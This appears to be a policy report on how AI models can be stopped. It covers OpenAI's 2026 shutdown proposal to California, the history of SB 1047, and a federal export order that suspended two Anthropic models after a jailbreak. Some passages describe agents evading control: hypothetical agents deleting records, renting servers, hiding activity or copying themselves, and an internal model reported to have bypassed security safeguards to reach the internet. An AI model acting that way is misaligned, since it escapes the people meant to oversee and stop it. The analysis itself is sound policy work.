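OpenAI proposed that developers, computing providers and companies that deploy models should each be responsible for the operations they control. Suppose an insurer builds a claims-handling agent on a developer's model, and the developer runs the model on rented servers. The insurer gave the agent its login to the claims database, so the insurer can cancel that login within minutes, but the developer cannot. The developer can refuse all requests from the insurer's account or withdraw the model from everybody. The computing provider can disconnect the servers, but it may not know what is running on them, and disconnecting them would probably interrupt other work.

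SB 53 puts its duties on developers, so this proposal would extend the law to cloud companies and to businesses that build on other companies' models. This makes sense because a legal duty to stop an agent achieves little if the company responsible can't stop it, and the insurer can stop its claims agent most quickly and with the least disruption. Dividing the duty this way would also reduce OpenAI's own share of the responsibility. If the claims agent began deleting records, OpenAI could point out that the insurer controlled the login.

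When several companies can stop the same agent, each may wait for another to do it, especially if stopping it means breaking a contract. An agent can also move beyond the companies watching it. If the insurer's agent used a company payment card to rent a server from a second provider and started a helper program there, that provider would control the machine without knowing it was involved in an emergency. A law that assigns responsibility based on control would need rules about who must warn whom, and how fast. It would probably also have to protect a provider that cuts off a customer in good faith after a developer's warning. The press accounts of the letter mention no such rules.

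### Open-weight models

OpenAI acknowledged that developers lose all control over some open-weight models. A downloaded copy can run without the developer's permission, and only its owner can change it. The developer can take down the original file or withdraw the licence, but existing copies will still work. A remote off-switch in the accompanying software would not help much, because the person running the copy can remove it.

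A law that required every developer to be able to shut down every copy of its model would therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covered. OpenAI's proposal avoids this by making developers responsible for the copies they run and other people responsible for theirs. This fits the company's wider policy. Lehane wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models compete on cost, control and speed of response rather than at the frontier.

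It also leaves a large gap, because the people who control downloaded copies include anyone who means to misuse one, and they will not obey a legal duty to switch it off. Many will live outside California. Computing providers could disconnect a copy on rented servers once somebody has identified it, but they can't reach a copy on a private machine. California's advisers conceded in their November report that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*.

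Lehane expects open models to come steadily closer to the present frontier, which would make the gap more dangerous. The last reliable moment to stop an open-weight model is before its developer publishes the weights, so testing before release has to provide much of the protection that a shutdown mechanism provides for other models.

### Technical assessments and compliance audits

In its letter, OpenAI supported outside scrutiny but proposed splitting it into two jobs. Technical assessors would examine the evidence that a model is safe and check whether its safeguards work. Compliance auditors would check whether the company had followed its published rules and the law. Audits would take place every year, and technical assessments whenever serious risks arose in training, testing or internal use.

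Checking whether a developer keeps its shutdown commitments takes different skills from judging whether its shutdown procedure would work. If a developer has promised to rehearse an emergency shutdown twice a year, an auditor can confirm from the records that the rehearsals took place, without knowing much about AI. Researchers would have to judge whether the procedure would work on an agent that hides its activity or copies itself to another server. A company could easily pass the audit with a procedure that would fail in a real emergency.

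Audits are better suited to disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group claimed the release had broken SB 53 because OpenAI had not followed its own published rules. OpenAI disputed this. An auditor could try to settle such a dispute by comparing the company's conduct with its rules, without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

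AB 1405, the California law that sets up the state's registry of AI auditors, already covers audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matter under audit. AB 1405 does not require companies to hire an auditor, but OpenAI's proposal would require it every year.

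A yearly visit is too infrequent to catch most emergencies, so the technical assessments matter more for stopping a model. But these happen only after someone decides that a serious risk has arisen. If the developer decides, the assessors will come only when it is already worried, and a developer that sees no reason to worry is more dangerous. Assessors who work inside the company all the time could raise the alarm themselves. According to Stanciuc, Politico reported that OpenAI supported in-house auditors.

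OpenAI began a version of this in November, when it signed agreements with four outside organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described their assignments:

- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, some of them unreleased, could covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.
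- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI carries out after training.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they are in training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will also publish what it finds.

The assessors may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo's work is directly relevant to whether anyone would notice that a model needed to be stopped. But none of the four assignments, as ITPro described them, tests whether OpenAI can shut a model down.

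Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs so that the labs would keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The accounts of OpenAI's letter do not mention a state-run fund like the one Anthropic proposed.

OpenAI asked California to develop common standards for assessments with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes measurement and technical standards. Without common standards, two assessors could test the same model in different ways and get results that can't be compared. A developer could then favour whichever test was easier to pass. A standard for shutdowns might specify how quickly each mechanism must take effect and how to test it on an agent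 that resists. NIST does not regulate companies, so involving it would not give any official the power to stop a model. But it would tie California's rules to a federal agency while Newsom was accusing President Trump of leaving AI regulation to the companies.

### When a developer does not act

The main objection to OpenAI's proposal is that a company required to stop a model may not do so, for instance because it fears losing ground to competitors. OpenAI's own experience shows that this fear is reasonable. In September 2026, after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, according to Business Standard, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI later wrote that the pause came at a "real competitive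 cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs followed comparable standards. The pause is some evidence that a developer will stop despite the competitive disadvantage, but a company with less money or a closer rival might not.

Audits only partly answer the objection. A yearly audit might reveal that a company should have shut a model down, but possibly many months after the damage. Technical assessors could find out sooner and, if their terms allowed it, tell the public. Publicity can influence a company that cares about its reputation, but under the proposal as reported, the assessors could not appeal to anyone with the power to order a shutdown.

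Fines would have to be much larger than those in SB 53. A company at the act's revenue threshold takes in nearly $1.4 million a day. If suspending its whole service cut off that revenue, one day offline would cost it more than the $1 million maximum fine for one violation. The largest developers earn far more, so the fine would matter even less to them. Legislators could treat each day of refusal as a new violation, or set the fine as a share of revenue. The press accounts do not include a figure from OpenAI.

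Lawsuits by victims could cost a developer more than any fine under SB 53, which gives it a reason to act early. Audits may weaken that reason a little. Mondaq noted that under one of California's new laws, an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm done by AI. That rewards companies for submitting to audits, but an audit that missed the problem could also help a careless developer defend itself.

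OpenAI's proposal would help most when a developer is willing to stop a dangerous model but hasn't prepared to do so. The developer would have working shutdown mechanisms and an outside check on its safeguards before it needed them. If a developer refused to stop a model, the state could only impose whatever punishment legislators had attached. The state shutdown order that Newsom's advisers recommended in November is meant for such refusals.

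### How OpenAI came to ask for more regulation

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024. In a letter to Newsom the following August, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without improving safety, and asked California to align its rules with national and emerging global standards. Newsom signed SB 53 seven weeks later.

By August 2026, OpenAI wanted California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, described it as a law OpenAI had opposed, but in September Lehane listed it among the laws the company had supported. The two descriptions may refer to different times.

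At a public hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reported. Within two weeks, OpenAI called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

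Lehane later described one requirement that OpenAI had advocated in California. A developer would have to notify victims promptly in writing if, during development or evaluation, its model got past another organisation's security controls without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed protected systems or confidential information. This would fill much of the gap that Snow had pointed out, because it would apply even if nobody had died or been injured. The notice would help victims repair the damage and look for stolen passwords, but the requirement would not oblige the developer to stop anything.

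Fortune (2026) quoted an expert who thought that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of OpenAI's intention. A company that has already paid for monitoring and outside assessments benefits when the law makes its rivals pay for them too. That is a reason to read the details closely, but it doesn't make the requirements less useful.

OpenAI's plan for federal law, the *Blueprint for Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, contains much of what later appeared in the October letter. It would require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to longform.social. They would also have to publish transparency reports, report critical incidents, secure unreleased weights and protect whistleblowers. Shreeya Deshpande, an analyst at Everest Group, called the plan a credible middle path between voluntary commitments and licensing. Under licensing,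 a developer would need a government's permission before going ahead.

The blueprint also helps explain why OpenAI separates assessments from audits. Lehane wrote that the company would prefer the federal government to require technical assessments, because assessors see highly sensitive information and need consistent standards for qualifications, security and access. OpenAI was more comfortable with state audits. In a post on state and federal action, it listed the core elements it wanted states to have in common: a safety framework with published risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. The list did not include a duty to shut down a model, so the October letter went a good deal further than OpenAI's earlier state policy.

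In a statement on 9 September, before OpenAI made this proposal, Lehane called for mandatory national regulation tied to what models can do, and said that OpenAI would support state laws until Congress acted. The company endorsed four California bills that day, including SB 813 and AB 1405, and acknowledged that it had reconsidered some of them because of the recent jump in capabilities. Lehane also argued that developers should have to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intentions and show that their safeguards work. Such monitoring would make a shutdown requirement much more useful, because a developer can act only on threats it has noticed.

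In the same statement, Lehane wrote that governments should establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". Of OpenAI's policy statements in 2026, this one came closest to giving governments a role in stopping development. If Congress wrote such limits into law, a company could no longer decide for itself how much danger was acceptable. Lehane did not say who would decide whether a company had exceeded a limit, or who would make it stop.

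### The essay of 30 November

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people) becomes relative to humans. They wrote that even a system that shared human values perfectly might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

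The essay sets out two principles for shared standards. First, there should be a limit on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which should rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Second, a developer should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

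OpenAI proposed measuring capability with perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word, or in practice the next word fragment, of a text. If a model gives the correct word an average probability (a geometric mean) of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. Better models have lower perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and promised to publish its own models' figures over time, even though competitors could learn from them.

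A law could not rely on this measure yet. The result depends on which text the model has to predict and how the model divides that text into fragments, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who presented the idea on 22 November, acknowledged this problem and also that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reported that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. Amodei nevertheless welcomed the measure as a step towards a common way of describing capability.

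The essay does not say where the first limit should lie, who would check and enforce it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The labs would agree on the standards among themselves, and Diario TI noted that the essay gives governments no specific role. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" and said that the details would matter a lot. Amodei, in an essay published a few hours earlier, wanted the law to let public authorities block training or deployment.

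OpenAI has not withdrawn its call for binding rules, and Lehane said in September that industry standards should complement federal law rather than replace it. But the November essay gives governments a smaller role than Lehane did when he asked them to decide when development should stop.

It also gives them a smaller part than OpenAI's leaders once proposed. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence altogether would be risky and difficult, since it might take something like a global surveillance regime. That year OpenAI's leaders also proposed international oversight of the most advanced systems, with independent inspections and possible restrictions on deployment, as Business Standard recalled. They were then willing to let an outside body restrict a dangerous system, a power that neither the October letter, as reported, nor the November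 essay would give to anyone.

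## The 2024 bill that would have required a full shutdown capability

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by Senator Scott Wiener, combined early versions of what OpenAI and Anthropic proposed in 2026. It would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction against a developer that broke the bill's rules. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Newsom vetoed it a month later, so no developer had to comply with it and no court interpreted it.

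### What a full shutdown meant

The bill applied to "covered models", mainly those trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. When the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed the bill that June, the most advanced models had been trained with roughly a tenth of that computation.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defined a full shutdown as "the cessation of operation of all of the following":

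- the training of a covered model;
- a covered model controlled by a developer;
- all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer.

Derivatives included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and some fine-tuned copies, meaning copies trained further on additional data. A developer that halted a training run while its researchers went on using a finished copy would not have carried out a full shutdown. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies covered only those whose fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a copy that the developer had fine-tuned for less might have escaped the definition. A court could perhaps have avoided that result by treating such a copy as the covered model itself.

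Before training a model, developers would have needed the capability to "promptly enact" a full shutdown. This matters because a model can cause harm before it is finished. The bill did not define "promptly". When carrying out a shutdown, developers would have had to consider, as appropriate, whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill left each developer to decide which emergencies called for a shutdown. The developer had to describe these conditions in detail in a written safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy, and follow the protocol. A developer could therefore choose conditions that would rarely require a shutdown, but a separate clause limited how much it would gain by doing so. The developer could not use or release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties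 from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. This ban covered internal use, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance.

SB 1047 would also have required cloud companies to be able to promptly shut down whatever a customer was using to train or run models, if the customer rented enough computing power to train a covered model. The duty applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, which could reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. OpenAI's 2026 proposal divides responsibility in a similar way, but it also includes businesses that deploy other companies' models. SB 1047 placed no shutdown duty on those businesses.

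### What the attorney general could ask a court to do

In the June version of the bill, the attorney general could ask a court for a restraining order, an injunction, a full shutdown, or the deletion of a model and its weights. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, these remedies were available only in response to harm or to an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

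Wiener's amendments in August removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion. The final text allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief", along with damages and any other relief the court thought appropriate. Writing for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the change brought the bill closer to existing California law. Under that law, a court grants an injunction only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury.

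A judge could probably still have ordered a developer to stop running a model, since that is an ordinary use of an injunction. But the developer's lawyers would have pointed out that legislators had considered naming shutdown as a remedy and then removed it.

The August amendments also limited fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum was 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that had just passed the $100 million threshold, that meant up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for each later one, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

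Under the 2024 bill, the attorney general could have brought a case without first needing an evaluator's finding, unlike under Anthropic's 2026 proposal. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, on request, hand over their unredacted protocols and audit reports.

However, the attorney general would have had to show that the developer had broken the law. This would have been easiest if the developer was selling a dangerous model or using it internally for ordinary work. It would have been harder if the model was still being trained or tested, because the ban on unreasonable risk did not apply then. The attorney general would have had to argue, for example, that the developer had inadequate security or had not taken reasonable care to prevent the danger. Anthropic's proposal expressly covers development.

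### Open-weight models and modified copies

The shutdown clause alarmed people who publish open-weight models or build on them. An early version of the bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model and all its copies on every computer "within the custody, control, or possession of a person". Read broadly, that included the computers of strangers who had downloaded the model. Wiener maintained that the clause applied only to models in the developer's possession and promised to make this clear, Transformer's *Wiener* reported.

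By early June the bill referred only to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded models obtained under a standard, non-negotiated licence. The California Chamber of Commerce still objected. It argued that the exclusions were hard to interpret, that developers would still have to build shutdown capabilities into their models, and that they might be liable for uses they could not foresee or block. It said the user who intended the harm should be liable.

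The Assembly committee responded by rewriting the definition. A developer could now put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trained or ran a model, and derivatives outside the developer's control no longer counted. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". But the new wording defined a full shutdown as stopping "any" of the three items, so a developer might have complied by being able to stop just one. It also did not limit the second item to models under the developer's control. The final text corrected both problems.

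These changes answered the legal objection but did not solve the safety problem. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, thezvi supported the exemption as a clarification of what the bill had always meant, but pointed out that it made open-weight models impossible to shut down. The bill still offered some protection before the weights were published. Releasing them counted as making the model available, so the ban on unreasonable risk applied, and developers had to consider in their tests what others might do to the model afterwards.

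Under the committee's version, responsibility for a model passed from its original developer to whoever fine-tuned it only once the fine-tuning had used 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computation that brought a model under the bill. The committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much retraining. It cited OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (fragments of text) could begin to change a model's behaviour, and leaked and possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

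The August amendments did little to close this gap. They permanently required anyone else to spend at least $10 million on fine-tuning a model before becoming a "developer" with duties under the bill. This protected small companies that adapt existing models, but it meant that many people could change a model's behaviour without taking on those duties. Another amendment gave the original developer some protection. Calvin explained that the developer would not be responsible for harm done with a modified model if access to its model had not materially helped the person who did it.

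### What OpenAI and Anthropic said in 2024

OpenAI opposed the bill outright. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affected national security and American competitiveness. It said that states building their own expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear risks would compete with federal agencies for scarce specialists. The company also warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It saw a role for states in narrower matters such as bias in hiring, deepfakes and building data centres.

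OpenAI's letter did not discuss the shutdown clause. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". That was slightly unfair, because OpenAI objected to giving enforcement to the attorney general and oversight to a new state board. But its argument was about which government should act, and would have applied to almost any state law on frontier models.

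In a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood and proposed a long list of changes. Its main complaint was "pre-harm enforcement", meaning that the state could sue a company over the quality of its precautions before anything had gone wrong. Anthropic argued that AI safety was too new for this. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and the company found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product launch. It also argued that a state agency with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong things.

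Anthropic wanted the law to work mainly by deterrence. Developers would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about following it, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability. Deterrence does not stop a model that is about to cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic made an exception for that case. The state could still act before any harm occurred against "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety".

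Anthropic's proposed changes would have kept the requirement for a shutdown capability. Anthropic did ask legislators to delete the section on computing clusters, which contained the cloud companies' shutdown duty, saying that the section's customer checks duplicated federal requirements. It also wanted to replace the remedy of deleting a model's weights with "full securing", under which a developer would destroy all but a minimal number of highly protected copies. Full securing would have preserved an asset that had taken enormous time and resources to create, and it could have been reversed if a court had misjudged the danger.

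Legislators adopted many of these changes but kept the duties on cloud companies. In its letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic called the amended bill "substantially improved" and said its benefits likely outweighed its costs, but it was not certain of this and did not ask him to sign. It still had concerns, including the attorney general's power to seek injunctions before harm occurred, though it acknowledged that the amendments had considerably narrowed such early enforcement.

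### How far the companies had moved by October 2026

In 2026 Anthropic proposed allowing a court-ordered suspension when there is an imminent risk of catastrophic harm, a condition almost the same as the exception it proposed in July 2024. Its view of when a court should step in had therefore changed less than its criticism of injunctions might suggest. Its view of what the state should do before an emergency changed more. In 2024 it wanted to drop the proposed state division for frontier models and let companies work out good practice, but by 2026 it wanted the state to oversee the developers' evaluators.

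Anthropic had allowed for such a shift in its August 2024 letter, suggesting that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once best practices were better established. The October 2026 letter came two years and two months later. However, Anthropic based its 2026 case for stricter rules on how capable models had become, not on best practices having settled.

Anthropic has been fairly consistent on the role of the states. In 2024 it accepted that federal law might be the best way to handle national security questions, but doubted that Congress would act in time. In October 2026 it argued that California could become a model for other states, Infobae reported.

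OpenAI's position changed more than Anthropic's, from wanting states to keep to narrower matters in 2024 to asking California in 2026 to require emergency shutdown mechanisms for frontier models. Its 2024 letter had not objected to the bill's shutdown clause. OpenAI attributed its change of mind on some other California bills to the recent jump in capabilities, but press accounts of its October letter include no reason for the shutdown proposal.

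### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, did not object to the shutdown clause. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to train them. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised it for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

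Newsom's point about smaller models is sound, but it supports covering more models rather than exempting the largest ones. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. His point about settings suits a tool built for one purpose, such as screening job applicants, better than a general-purpose model. The same general-purpose model can summarise a customer's emails and help someone attack a power company, and its developer cannot make it safe for only one of those uses.

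Newsom did not share OpenAI's view that frontier safety should be left to the federal government. He wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act, but that it had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. By September 2026, AI agents had attacked real companies, which gave him a kind of evidence that was missing in 2024.

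His executive order that month returned to three elements of the vetoed bill, as CalMatters noted: a kill switch, outside scrutiny of developers, and wider reporting of incidents. On the first two, the order raised the possibility of going further than SB 1047, with on-site evaluators and continual checks of the kill switch, whereas the bill would have had an outside auditor check compliance once a year. On incidents, the order would only bring California closer to the 2024 bill, which would have required a report whenever a model's unrequested autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if no harm had yet occurred.

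Wiener told CalMatters he was glad that the framework he laid out in 2024 was "still being used to guide policy in 2026". But Newsom's list omitted the bill's strongest provisions: the ban on using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the shutdown duty on cloud companies, and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction against a developer.

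## The federal order against two Anthropic models in June 2026

California had no power to stop a model, but the federal government used export law to do so. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

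### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling preparations for a cyberattack. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that got past its safeguards.

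Amazon phoned administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, citing an unspecified national security threat. Anthropic left them running. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026) had set a script to send Fable a greeting every minute. The script got its last answer just before 9:58 p.m. and an error message a minute later, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived.

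About a day passed between Amazon's call and the shutdown, much of it spent in talks. The letter took effect at once, with no judge, hearing or public notice. Unlike the phone calls, it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times.

Anthropic shut down much more than the order required because it had no way to check users' nationality. The order applied to foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not to US citizens or permanent residents, so the company's American staff were still allowed to use both models. It also did not prevent Anthropic from training a successor. Anthropic's older models stayed available, including Opus 4.8, the alternative named in the error message Willison received. If Anthropic had been able to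 check nationality, most American customers might have noticed nothing. Anthropic's inability to carry out a partial stop is a good practical reason to make developers prepare several kinds of stop in advance, as both it and OpenAI later urged California to do.

### Whether using a model is an export

The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but this one was broader than any before it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

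The letter cited two legal provisions, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under that act lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave that risk as his reason and named China and Russia, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

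The regulation on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but the order required a licence for every foreign national, including, for example, a lawyer in Toronto. Mayer Brown called this use of the rule unprecedented.

A more basic problem is that users never receive the model. Its weights stay on servers, and users send prompts and get answers back. Reddie (2026) pointed out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export law assumes a controlled item moves from one country to another, whereas only access to the model's abilities crosses the border. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover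 it.

The department could also rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubted that this would work, because someone who reads a model's answers sees neither its weights nor its code. The department would probably reply that a rival can train its own model on a huge number of those answers, a process called distillation. The essay compared distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form. This is laborious but possible, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code.

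Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority was plausible. He noted that export rules define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks, and a model's answer might contain such information. That argument supports controls on dangerous answers, but to justify banning all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein saw the clearest case for controlling the model's weights. That control would not have covered ordinary users and would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

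### The evidence about the jailbreak

The letter did not say what was wrong with the models. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The public learned of the government's case mainly from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak amounting to the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

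*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account, after Anthropic had studied Amazon's report. The researchers had got Fable to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, who told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask.

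Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models and the tasks, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. The government published nothing comparable. An administration official told Axios that these models were singled out because no others passed the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, the flaws in Amazon's report mattered less than the possibility that the same technique would give the public access to Mythos's full abilities. This fear is reasonable, since Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Testing it would have required trying the technique on harder and more dangerous tasks. Anthropic said that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and the government gave no public evidence that it did.

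At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, denied that a phone call had prompted the order. S&P Global (2026) quoted him as saying that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that researchers at that centre tested Fable's safeguards, both as they were in June and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

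### The terms on which the models returned

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign staff and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the approved users were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Officials could choose who used Mythos, but anyone could sign up for Fable, which stayed off for five more days. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models.

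By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous, the classifier made Fable slightly less useful with little gain in safety.

Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the jailbreak. Lutnick's letter, quoted in Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, listed three: to detect and address security risks, to inform the government of malicious activity, and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. The company said it would give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and computing power to test them. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed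 or Anthropic broke its commitments, which gave the government lasting influence over Anthropic's releases without any new law. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that had represented one of Anthropic's customers, noted that the letter set no criteria for bringing the controls back and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

The government was gaining similar influence over OpenAI. At the White House's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small number of government-approved partners, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*. OpenAI said this should not become the long-term default. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government before release, and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. After the action against Anthropic,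 developers had good reason to treat the voluntary system as compulsory. Kessler told the July hearing that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the system.

### The effect on customers

Anthropic said the order had forced it to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Users could switch to Opus 4.8, but a business that had designed its product around Fable had to test and perhaps rebuild it without knowing how long the ban would last. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, said Fable was integral to building and operating its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Axios reported that the loss also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

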